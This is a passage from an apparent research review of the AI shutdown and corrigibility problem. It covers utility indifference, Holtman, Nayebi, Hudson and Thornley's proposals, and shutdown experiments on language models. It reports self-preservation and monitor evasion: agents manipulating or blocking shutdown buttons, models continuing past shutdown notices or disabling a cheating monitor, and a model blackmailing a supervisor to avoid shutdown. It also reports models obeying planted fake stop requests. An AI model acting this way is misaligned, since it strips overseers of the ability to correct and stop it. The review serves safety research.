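If the explosion worlds average 2 points and the others average 10, every explosion world gains 8 points. The explosion worlds keep their order relative to one another, but the AI becomes indifferent to whether the explosion occurs. The programmers can do this without understanding $u$, but they need to be able to read and change it.

Armstrong preferred a quantum measurement because its probability stays fixed. If the AI became certain that $X = 0$ was impossible, the correction would average over worlds with zero probability, which means dividing zero by zero. A button press is less suitable because people decide whether to press the button based on what they see, which the AI can affect.

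Soares and colleagues nonetheless applied a version of the method to the button. They kept $U_N$ for the case without a press, and used $U_S + f(a_1)$ for the case with one. The correction $f$ has to make the two cases equally good on average after each first action:

$$E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] = E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1] + f(a_1).$$

Rearranging gives

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1].$$

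The first term replaces the normal utility the agent loses through shutdown, and the second cancels whatever it expected to gain from shutdown. In the example, shutdown is now worth 10 after honest work and 9 after either of the other actions. The three actions are therefore worth 10, 9 and 9, whatever the chance of the button being pressed. Doubling the utilities makes the actions worth 20, 18 and 18, and the agent still works honestly.

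By Theorem 3, the agent shuts down after a press. Its first action is in the past by then, so $f$ adds the same number to every remaining option and doesn't affect which is best. By Theorem 4, the agent always prefers the first action with the higher normal utility in the case without a press, so it won't give up any of that utility to change the chance of a press. So, by Theorem 5, until the agent observes the button, it acts exactly like a $U_N$ maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button.

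### Obedient successors and the coin toss

The same certainty causes two failures. Suppose the agent is about to write software for heavy machinery. Software that obeys the shutdown button gives a normal utility of 10. Software that ignores the button is slightly quicker to write and gives 10.01, but the machines would keep running after a press, giving a $U_S$ of −1,000 instead of 0.

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button. With the obedient software, $f$ is $10 - 0 = 10$. With the other, $f$ is $10.01 + 1{,}000 = 1{,}010.01$, which fully offsets the damage, so even after a press the agent expects $-1{,}000 + 1{,}010.01 = 10.01$. Theorem 6 generalizes this result. The agent takes even the smallest gain in normal utility, no matter how much it compromises safe shutdown. It also has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour when it rewrites its code.

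Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, attributes this objection to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, and traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility. Soares and colleagues expected the problem to be hard to fix, because the compensation is central to the method. They also noticed that their fourth and fifth conditions conflict. An agent that devotes any resources to obedient successors is no longer a pure $U_N$ maximizer, which would devote none. But an agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

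To see the second failure, suppose $U_N$ gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, its average utility without a press is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the average without a press would be 10. Because $f$ would raise the average with a press to 10 as well, the agent builds the arm.

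The arm moves the bad outcomes into the case that $f$ compensates, without making heads any more likely. In a more realistic setting, an agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that the programmers would press the button for it. Soares and colleagues thought this failure might be fixable by having the agent evaluate what its action would cause, instead of averaging over the worlds where nobody happens to press the button.

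Keeping the weights constant doesn't help. Arbital describes an agent that always weights the normal case at 75% and the shutdown case at 25%, regardless of the real chance of a press. It could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as if it had a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor suggested looking for an action that makes the assumed chance of a press correct, but a simple version of their proposal may have no such action. If an asteroid is 99% likely to hit Earth, a plan to press the button on impact makes a press 99% likely. Assuming 99%, the agent prefers to press only if the asteroid misses. That makes a press 1% likely, and assuming 1%, the agent prefers to press on impact again.

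### Where the two scales meet

Once the programmers have pressed the button or left it alone, the agent uses only one of the two utility functions, so the scale of that function doesn't matter. The relative scale of the two functions matters when the agent chooses $a_1$, because it then averages over both cases. In the simple combination, the programmers have to express $c$ in units of $U_N$. With $f$, the agent does the conversion itself, so the programmers could multiply $U_S$ by a thousand without changing the agent's behaviour.

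But this works by removing $U_S$ from the first choice entirely, which is why the agent won't use any resources to make its successors obedient. If it should use some of its resources for this, but not all, it needs a rule for how much normal work to give up for safe shutdown. Neither $U_N$ nor $U_S$ contains that rule, so someone has to choose it.

The first four conditions don't depend on the system having a utility function. People can ask a system without one to shut down on request, leave the button alone and build only obedient successors. But the reason to expect a system to interfere with the button applies only to an agent that compares what happens if the button is pressed with what happens if it isn't, or acts as if it did.

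### Holtman's balancing term

Koen Holtman, an independent researcher, thought the successor failure came partly from the three-step model. In that model, the utility function is outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) puts the agent's reward function inside a simulated world, where the agent's actions can change it. The agent judges possible futures by its current function, which includes the part about shutdown, so it usually has a reason to preserve that function.

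Holtman's agent collects rewards over many steps, and its utility is their total, with later rewards counting for less. At the moment of a press it receives

$$f_c = V_N - V_S,$$

where $V_N$ is the total it could have expected from carrying on under the normal reward, and $V_S$ is the total it expects under the shutdown reward.

The simulated agent runs a car factory. It gets 2 points for each petrol car until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points for each one after that. Electric cars always earn 1 point. At each step, the agent can build 10 cars, or build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier or later press. If it doesn't lobby, people press the button after six steps. Without the balancing term, the agent delayed the press whenever it had any lobbying power, sometimes past the end of the 25-step run. With the term, it didn't lobby at any level of lobbying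 power Holtman reports.

The agent still plans as if no press will come. In one run, it stopped production just before the press to improve the petrol line, and never used the improvement. It also wouldn't give up a single car to protect the machinery it would need to make electric cars. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 points whenever the reward available after a press would fall below a threshold. This works in the simulation, but the penalty is the kind of hand-picked exchange rate that $f$ was meant to make unnecessary.

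Holtman claims to meet all five conditions, plus a sixth about maintaining the equipment needed for shutdown. The claim about the fourth assumes that advanced agents will usually want stoppable sub-agents because their own plans may change. The shutdown reward does not always provide this incentive. It counts finished cars, so a sub-agent that makes only petrol engines does not lower the main agent's reward after a press, and the main agent has no incentive to make it stoppable. The proofs also assume that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function alone. This was false in one simulation, where the agent accepted an offer of six free petrol cars to delete the balancing term and then began to lobby.

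### Value estimates and language models

Many reinforcement learners, which improve by trial and error from rewards, already estimate quantities like $V_N$ using a critic, the part of the system that predicts how much reward will follow from a situation. A developer who trained a second critic on the shutdown reward could compute an approximate $f_c$.

The estimates don't have to be perfect. In the three-action example, suppose the correction is wrong by the same amount after every first action. The agent still works honestly as long as the error is less than 2.5 in either direction. If resisting and inviting each reduce utility by only 0.1 units instead of 1, this limit falls to 0.25. A capable agent will probably find ways to interfere that lose little utility, so it needs more accurate estimates.

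Some learners are indifferent to interruptions without any correction. Arbital describes work by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on two standard methods, Q-learning and SARSA. Suppose a robot in a doorway can earn 10 points by walking on, but half the time people stop it and it gets nothing. A Q-learner values the doorway by the best action available there, so it keeps the value at 10. SARSA uses the rewards that actually follow, so its estimate falls towards 5 and it may learn to avoid the doorway. A small change to SARSA fixes this. But the Q-learner is indifferent to interruptions only because it can't represent them, and according to Arbital, a generally intelligent system probably wouldn't have this limitation.

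A language model in ordinary use gives probabilities for the next piece of text. It has no $U_N$ or $U_S$ and no built-in estimate of how well things will turn out under either, so $f$, the difference between two such estimates, isn't defined for it. Researchers could fit utilities to the model's choices, as Mazeika and colleagues did, and calculate an $f$ from those, but this would correct only their description of the model, not the model itself. They could also attach critics during training and include $f$ in the reward. Like retraining the delivery robot with extra points for leaving the sign up, this might work, but the derivation of $f$ doesn't guarantee it.

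### Uncertainty about what people want

Another approach keeps utilities but makes the agent unsure of them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the Off-Switch Game in 2017, and Nayebi (2025) adapted it in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. In the game, an agent can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. The agent's goal is to maximize the person's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what that utility is.

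Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately has an expected utility of 2, and switching off has an expected utility of 0. If the agent waits, the person allows the action only if it is good, so waiting has an expected utility of 6. The agent doesn't need a correction term because it measures everything on the person's utility scale.

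The agent's incentive to wait depends on how reliable the person is. If the person makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting. With these payoffs, the agent prefers waiting to acting only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent is. An agent that is 90% confident won't wait for anyone who errs more than 10% of the time. Nayebi cites a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information can sometimes make the agent less willing to wait.

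Soares and colleagues had already objected to this approach in 2015. Suppose programmers build an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction, leave it uncertain about what satisfies them, and plan to complain if it does something alarming. The agent has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and to stop anyone from switching it off to end the drugging. The programmers' mistake is in their rule for what counts as good, and the agent is uncertain only about what satisfies people, not about that rule.

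A reader commenting on *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* defended a broader version, in which the agent is uncertain about human values as a whole. Such an agent would take a genuine shutdown request as evidence that it has probably made a mistake, but would learn nothing from a request it had forced or faked. The reader concedes that this kind of corrigibility may stop working once the agent knows more about human values than people do. It also depends on the programmers having correctly directed the agent toward human values, and they would need the button precisely because they might get this wrong.

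### Nayebi's ranked utilities

Nayebi begins with an impossibility result about an agent that maximizes a single stream of rewards. In the worlds it covers, switching off gives a reward of zero forever, a tampering action replaces all later rewards with a number more than twice as large as any legitimate one, and some catastrophic states have positive rewards. The agent won't switch off while it can expect more than zero from continuing, and it tampers whenever it can. In some of these worlds, it also goes through a catastrophe to reach a larger reward. So no single reward function meets all five conditions in every world of this type.

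The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. One assumption is that the agent values whatever reward it will receive after tampering. Holtman's agent would instead judge the tampering by its current reward function, and might well refuse. The result is therefore more worrying for systems that pursue the reward signal itself.

Nayebi replaces the single reward with five utilities, in order of importance: waiting for the person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, with weights chosen so that less important utilities can't outweigh a more important one. Nayebi proves that the best policy in a one-round game always waits and tells the truth.

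A weighted sum of five numbers is still a single number. The design escapes the impossibility result because the one-round game has no tampering action and the sum rewards waiting directly. The weights needed depend on how much the task can be worth. If the task utility lies between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, a weight of 43 for waiting can be enough, with suitable weights for the rest. If the task could be worth 100, those weights would no longer come with a guarantee. The designer must know the limits of the task utility in advance or cap it at chosen limits.

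The proof bounds the risk of failure over many rounds, but larger weights are enough only if the agent values a reward one step away at less than a third of an immediate one. Otherwise, the designer has to limit the size of the rewards. New agents are corrigible because the design has them copy the five utilities. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one an attacker has modified, will ever break the rules.

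For language models, Nayebi suggests measurable proxies. Deference, for example, could be measured by the probability the model gives to a stop signal, and truthfulness by fact-checking against retrieved documents. These measurements can be used in a training reward, but the guarantee applies only to a system that comes close to maximizing the weighted sum.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

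Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives the agent an option to refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown request, at no cost. The agent then has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests. Hudson next rewards it for each action as if it had refused, and adds a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts:

$$R_C = Q(\text{action, refusing updates}) + \delta \;\text{ if it accepts.}$$

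Here $Q$ is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it took the action, refused all updates and kept pursuing that goal. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, $R_C$, although $Q$ can include predicted rewards far in the future.

In the three-action example, honest work with refusal is worth 10, and resisting or inviting with refusal is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the best choice is honest work with acceptance, at 10.1. Any positive bonus gives the same result, so nobody has to find an exchange rate. The coin trick also fails. The arm would press the button after tails, but the forecast assumes that the agent refuses to shut down, so tails is still worth nothing to the agent. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching.

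This method solves more of the shutdown problem than $f$ does, but it has its own conditions. The original goal must not include its own survival as an end in itself, and interfering with requests must leave the agent at least slightly worse off. To get obedient successors, Hudson adds a penalty larger than any possible difference in the value of the agent's actions, and assumes a known list of actions that create disobedient agents, but doesn't define such actions in general. The method also gives the agent a working way to refuse correction, which is a risk if training fails to instil the preference for accepting it.

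A critic can estimate $Q$, so the transformation suits reinforcement learners. Hudson trained agents in a small grid where two kinds of tile, official and unofficial update channels, could send a shutdown signal, and where each kind had a button that disabled it. The agents were supposed to disable only the unofficial channel and to accept any official request they triggered on the way to their target. Agents trained with the transformation usually did this, while those trained with ordinary rewards, bonuses for being shut down, or hard-coded obedience almost never did. In a second, fruit-picking grid, large bonuses for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation.

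Hudson also described the transformed goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected in their reasoning that they intended to cheat. When Hudson told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When he gave them the transformed goal, they did so 1.0% of the time, although they cheated about as often. The models followed a written description of the goal, with no critic supplying a value for $Q$. Hudson did not test a plain instruction to leave the monitor alone, which may have worked just as well as the transformation.

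## Corrigibility without a utility function

The agenda's broader question about correction is what sort of reasoning would reflect that an agent is incomplete and potentially flawed. Soares and Fallenstein posed this question without mentioning a button or a utility function. Soares and colleagues expect an agent that reasons this way to tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off. They also expect it to avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to stay correctable as it rewrites its own code and builds other systems. An agent could do all this without a utility function, and Soares and colleagues suspected that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization.

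*Corrigibility* argues against keeping the utility function and adding penalties for bad behaviour. If an agent would still gain from misleading its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that don't count as deception under the penalty's definition. The paper compares this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. It aims instead for an agent with no reason to start looking, so we need to know which preferences give an agent that reason.

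### Thornley's theorems

In 2024, Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who argued that there are no coherence theorems, proved a result about shutdown that doesn't assume a utility function. The agent in this result can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, say 50%, 10% or 90%. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists six assumptions:

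- Menu-independence: how the agent ranks two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Transitivity: the same condition as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- Monotonicity: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
- Indifference to shifts: if it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't care about moving probability from one to the other.
- Backward induction: it predicts what would happen after each action and judges the action by that prediction.
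- Indifference to tampering: it doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

Suppose the agent prefers staying on to being shut down. By backward induction, it treats leaving the button alone as a 50% chance of staying on and preventing a press as a 90% chance. Because it doesn't mind tampering in itself, staying on after tampering is as good as staying on without it. The two options therefore differ only in the chance of staying on, so by monotonicity the agent prevents the press. By the same reasoning, an agent that prefers being shut down causes a press.

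The proof doesn't depend on how strongly the agent prefers one to the other, and it doesn't use completeness, continuity or the full independence axiom. An agent that refuses any risk of deceiving its operators has no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, but the theorem still applies to it if it prefers to stay on and can block the button without deceiving anyone. The theorem's last assumption, however, goes beyond expected utility theory, because a utility maximizer could violate it by assigning a low value to every history in which it touched the button.

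So the worry about the button depends on the agent having a preference between staying on and shutting down, not on its having a utility function. A second theorem suggests that agents with complete preferences will usually have one. Suppose such an agent earns its user £0, £1 or £2 during either a short life or a long one, and prefers more money in lives of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short life with £1 and a long life with £1, it must prefer a long life with £2 to the short life with £1. So for each short life, there is at most one long life that it finds equally good. Of the nine possible pairs of a short life and a long one, it is indifferent in at most three and has a preference in at least six.

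Thornley's third theorem covers tampering that requires a sacrifice. Suppose an agent would rather have a poor day tomorrow than be shut down tonight, and would give up a little today to make tomorrow a good day. By transitivity, it will also give up a little today to avoid being shut down tonight and have that good day. An agent that never made sacrifices for later gains wouldn't do this, but it also wouldn't be very useful.

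This theorem also assumes completeness, so Thornley proposes dropping that axiom. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a capable agent that treats its goal as settled has a reason to make human overrides less likely, whatever the goal. The argument assumes the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, which include completeness, and Clark accepts that it doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences. But by Thornley's first theorem, gaps in an agent's preferences help only if they are between running for a longer time and running for a shorter time. An agent with gaps elsewhere will still block the button if it prefers staying on.

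### No preference about when to stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls the proposal Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent has preferences between many lives of the same length, but none between lives of different lengths. Improving a longer life by any amount does not make the agent prefer it to a shorter one.

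Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. If an agent prefers a good long life to a bad long life, but lacks a preference between either one and a short life, no utility function fits its preferences, because the short life would need the same value as both long lives.

POST is meant as a third line of defence, for when developers have failed to make an agent want what people want and have also failed to make it averse to resisting shutdown. Both aims involve complicated human judgements. For example, an agent that avoids shutdown by manipulating the user is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying the user is not. POST depends on how long the agent runs before shutdown, which is much simpler, so Thornley expects it to be easier to train. It is supposed to work even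 if the agent's only other preference is for more paperclips.

Outside toy problems, an agent rarely chooses how long it will run. It chooses between actions that make different lengths more or less likely. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies a rule called Neutrality+. Let $u(X \mid l)$ be the expected utility of option $X$ if the agent's life has length $l$. When the same finite set of lengths is possible under both options, the agent chooses $X$ over $Y$ if

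$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l).$$

The formula doesn't include the probabilities of the different lengths. In a hypothetical example, an agent earns money for its user and may be shut down on Monday or Friday.

| Action | Chance of Monday shutdown | Earnings if Monday | Earnings if Friday | Expected earnings | Neutrality+ total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 50% | £10 | £30 | £20 | £40 |
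| Block the button | 10% | £9 | £29 | £27 | £38 |

An agent that maximizes expected earnings blocks the shutdown button. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ leaves the button alone, because blocking it costs £1 whichever day the agent is shut down.

The agent under Neutrality+ still has a utility function for lives of each length, and it needs a common scale for them. If an action gains £2 in the Monday case and loses £3 in the Friday case, the choice depends on how much weight a pound in the Monday case gets relative to a pound in the Friday case. But no choice of scale makes blocking worthwhile if it leaves the agent worse off in both cases. Neutrality+ improves on utility indifference, which left the agent acting as if nobody would ever press the button. Under Neutrality+, the Monday case still counts, so the agent has a reason to prepare for it.

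The rule can still leave the agent a reason to touch the button. Take the agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and can build an arm that presses the button after tails. Suppose the coin lands heads 10% of the time. If the agent just watches, its expected utility is 1 given a long life and 1 given a short life, for a total of 2. With the arm, a long life always follows heads and a short life always follows tails, so the total is $10 + 0 = 10$. The agent builds the arm, as it did under utility indifference.

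*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) departs from a single known utility function in three ways. Its assistant has incomplete preferences and is unsure about the human preferences it tries to satisfy. It can also rank one consideration above any amount of another, which violates the continuity axiom.

### Training agents to choose at random

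Reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce random choice, because an agent that can always tell what situation it is in can do as well as possible without choosing randomly. Thornley's training method therefore lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and stops the agent from remembering which lengths it chose.

The reward is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. An agent goes through the same small grid many times, collecting coins before it is shut down. It can delay shutdown by stepping on a button. On run number $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

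$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}} \cdot \frac{c}{m}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of lengths available, $a$ is the number of earlier runs with the length the agent has now chosen, $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1.

Say there are two lengths, $\lambda$ is 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. Its first run earns 1. A second run of the same length earns about 0.95, and one of the other length earns about 1.05. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember the first run, so it does best by choosing each length half the time. Dividing by $m$ means a coin worth 4 in a long run earns no more than a coin worth 2 in a short run, if those are the most the agent could collect in each.

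Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on very simple agents, each of which learned a single grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 grids the networks had never seen. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length of its run, and neutrality as how evenly it chose between run lengths. With two standard training algorithms, the networks scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. They scored 11% and 18% higher for usefulness than networks trained with ordinary rewards, possibly because random choice made them less likely to memorize the training grids.

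Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model on written descriptions of grids, where it chose among five courses of action. It scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality on new prompts. A summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* describes a harder test, in which two models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. DReST training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training and on almost none afterward.

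This is encouraging because the models had to generalize from choosing at random to not paying. But an agent that followed Neutrality+ exactly would never pay, so a model that pays 30% of the time is still far from that. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Choosing from a list is much easier than working in an environment where the agent has to discover that it could interfere.

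### The price of neutrality

Usefulness in these experiments measures the share of available coins an agent collects in whichever run it chooses, not its total. Suppose an agent can get 2 coins in a short run, or 100 if it steps on the button first. A perfectly neutral agent that collects every available coin presses the button half the time, so it averages 51 coins instead of 100 but still has a usefulness of 1. Thorstad objects that this loss has no upper limit, since one can keep adding coins to the long run.

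He compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they'll be better off not paying their taxes. This person mistakenly treats going to jail as fixed, when not paying makes it more likely. A neutral agent similarly treats the length of its life as fixed, even though a longer life would often let it do more good.

Cullen and colleagues anticipated the objection. They admit that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that did well on that measure would have to prefer longer lives, which is the preference they want to remove. The grids also overstate how much neutrality reduces usefulness, because they let the agent choose with certainty how long it lives. Under Neutrality+, an agent that faces some chance of shutdown whatever it does won't choose at random whether to keep working, and will work well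 for however long it has. Neutrality does make the agent less useful when staying on is worth some effort and nobody objects. If running out of battery counts as shutdown, for example, a neutral robot won't make a detour to the charger just to keep going.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem doesn't establish that they are likely to. The theorem describes agents before anyone has asked them to shut down, and a request may change what an agent prefers. Thorstad's example is his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks but prefers to obey when he tells it to drop them.

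A shutdown request could change what an agent prefers in two ways. First, the request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that wants good outcomes may now prefer to shut down. The Off-Switch Game works this way. Second, an agent that respects people's wishes may object to tampering after a request, regardless of the consequences, which would violate Thornley's assumption that tampering doesn't matter in itself.

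Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't exclude such agents. But an agent with the right kind of respect for requests would already satisfy one of the first two lines of defence, and Thornley proposes POST for the case where both fail. Concern for people may not be enough either. Clark points out that an agent can care about people's welfare and still try to keep them from overriding it, since reducing the chance of an override needn't harm anyone.

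The two are also discussing different problems. Thorstad asks whether agents will resist shutdown when their actions would otherwise cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final). He argues that ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe goes far beyond not always doing what people want. That seems reasonable, but an agent could heed such warnings and still hide a software fault to avoid being corrected, which Soares and colleagues also wanted to prevent.

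### What interruptions teach

Thornley's theorems and Thorstad's objections both assume an agent that already has preferences. For learned systems, we also have to ask how training would produce a preference for staying switched on.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) supposes that an agent learns to maximize a reward function that fits its training, but that the training doesn't determine the rewards in unfamiliar situations. If a function favours shutting down in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training just as well. This new function favours avoiding shutdown if the agent cares enough about the future. With ten such states, each function that favours shutdown has ten counterparts that favour avoiding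 it.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't be completely undecided about stealing an unattended albino snake, and trained networks also generalize from familiar cases to new ones. This is a good objection to the assumed probabilities, but it doesn't show that training will generalize in the right direction. The argument Thorstad criticizes also assumes that the trained agent maximizes a reward function, which is far from certain for a language model.

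Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on interruptions does not assume that the agent maximizes a utility function. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, an interruption replaces the agent's intended behaviour with another. People can interrupt more and more reliably over time, but not so often that the agent can't learn. A method is safely interruptible if it eventually learns a policy that would collect the most reward possible without interruptions. Q-learning has this property as long as it explores enough.

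*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a grid for testing this, with a button that disables interruptions. Suppose the robot in the doorway has such a button, and a detour over it always earns 8 points. A Q-learner still values the direct route at 10, so it ignores the button. Policy-gradient methods make actions more likely when high rewards follow them. With interruptions, the direct route averages only 5, so an agent trained this way learns to step on the button. It can learn this without knowing what an interruption is or having any view about being switched off.

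This matters for language models because developers who train them with reinforcement learning usually use policy-gradient methods. If people stop a model during training and those runs receive less reward, training weakens whatever the model did beforehand and strengthens whatever helped it avoid being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong found that a simple change can sometimes make such methods safely interruptible.

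Leaving interrupted runs out of training would bring the direct route's average back to 10. But people tend to interrupt runs that are going badly, and if those runs are left out, training no longer discourages whatever made them go badly. The arm in the coin example similarly moved bad outcomes to where they didn't count.

Safe interruptibility is a property of the learning method, and the problem it addresses can arise without a utility function. But it covers only how interruptions affect what an agent learns. A safely interruptible method could still produce an agent that resists shutdown because it learned, in training without interruptions, to finish tasks no matter what.

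### Shutdown experiments on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Thorstad describes, gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would trigger a shutdown script. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

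Nobody had told these models to accept shutdown. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task reduced its rate to 67%. Telling it that the instruction took priority over all others reduced the rate to 2%.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, noticed in 2025 that the models might not know how to comply. To shut down, a model had to keep asking for the next problem, just as it would if it were ignoring the warning. According to Thorstad, when the researchers explained this in the strengthened instructions, resistance disappeared in all three models they tested. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could wipe and replace them.

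The experiments above used one artificial task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work. The recordings came from two collections of programming and command-line tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a dataset of real conversations with software developers. The study tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for 63,000 tests in all. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its authorized operator.

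Models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests to stop on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the same requests without signatures on both benchmarks. They had also planted fake requests in files and database results that the models read, and counted it as an error if a model stopped in response.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
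|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A low rate of resistance isn't clearly good when a model can't check who is asking. Gemini almost always stopped when its operator asked, but it also stopped for most of the fake requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests and all but one of the fake ones. Once it could check signatures, it obeyed every genuine request on these tasks.

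### Why the models carry on

Confusion probably explains much of the resistance. Clearer instructions eliminated it in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's tests, and the signature check reduced it for six of the seven models on Terminal-Bench. The check came with instructions on how to stop, so it may have removed more than doubt about who was asking. But on SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had verified that the request was genuine. Some of those may have been mistakes, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses there, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

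Other responses suggest that models continue because they have learned to finish what they start. Biyani and colleagues had a separate model label the reasons given, and it labelled 25.8% of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat as putting the task first. Kimi verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. It treated a warning to stop immediately because of its computing budget as a reason to work faster. In all three settings, models resisted least when told that the task had been cancelled. However, a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

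The 2014 worry is that an agent will reason instrumentally, resisting shutdown because it works out that being shut down would prevent it from achieving its goal. Instrumental reasoning and a habit of finishing tasks both predict that models will resist when a task is unfinished and stop when someone cancels it, so those results don't favor either explanation. The models that accepted being wiped and replaced are evidence against a desire to survive for its own sake, but weaker evidence against instrumental reasoning, because an agent that only wanted the maths problems solved might welcome a more capable replacement.

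The result closest to the 2014 worry comes from a different kind of experiment, by Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025). As Thorstad recounts, they gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Nobody had yet asked the model to stop, and blackmail was not a step in its ordinary work, so a habit of finishing tasks doesn't easily explain the threat. *ShutdownMod* couldn't have detected such behaviour because it recorded only how models responded once a request had arrived.

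A single fictional scenario can't establish that the model was reasoning from a stable goal. Researchers could test this more directly by keeping the task and the shutdown request the same and varying only whether another system will finish the work. A model that continues out of habit should resist about equally often in both cases, while one that reasons instrumentally should resist only when its shutdown would leave the work undone. The second model should also be willing to give up more to prevent the shutdown when more work is at stake. If a model showed this instrumental pattern across many kinds of task, after clear and verified instructions to stop, that would confirm the worry in the 2014 agenda whether or not the model contained a utility function.

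## Value specification: learning what people want

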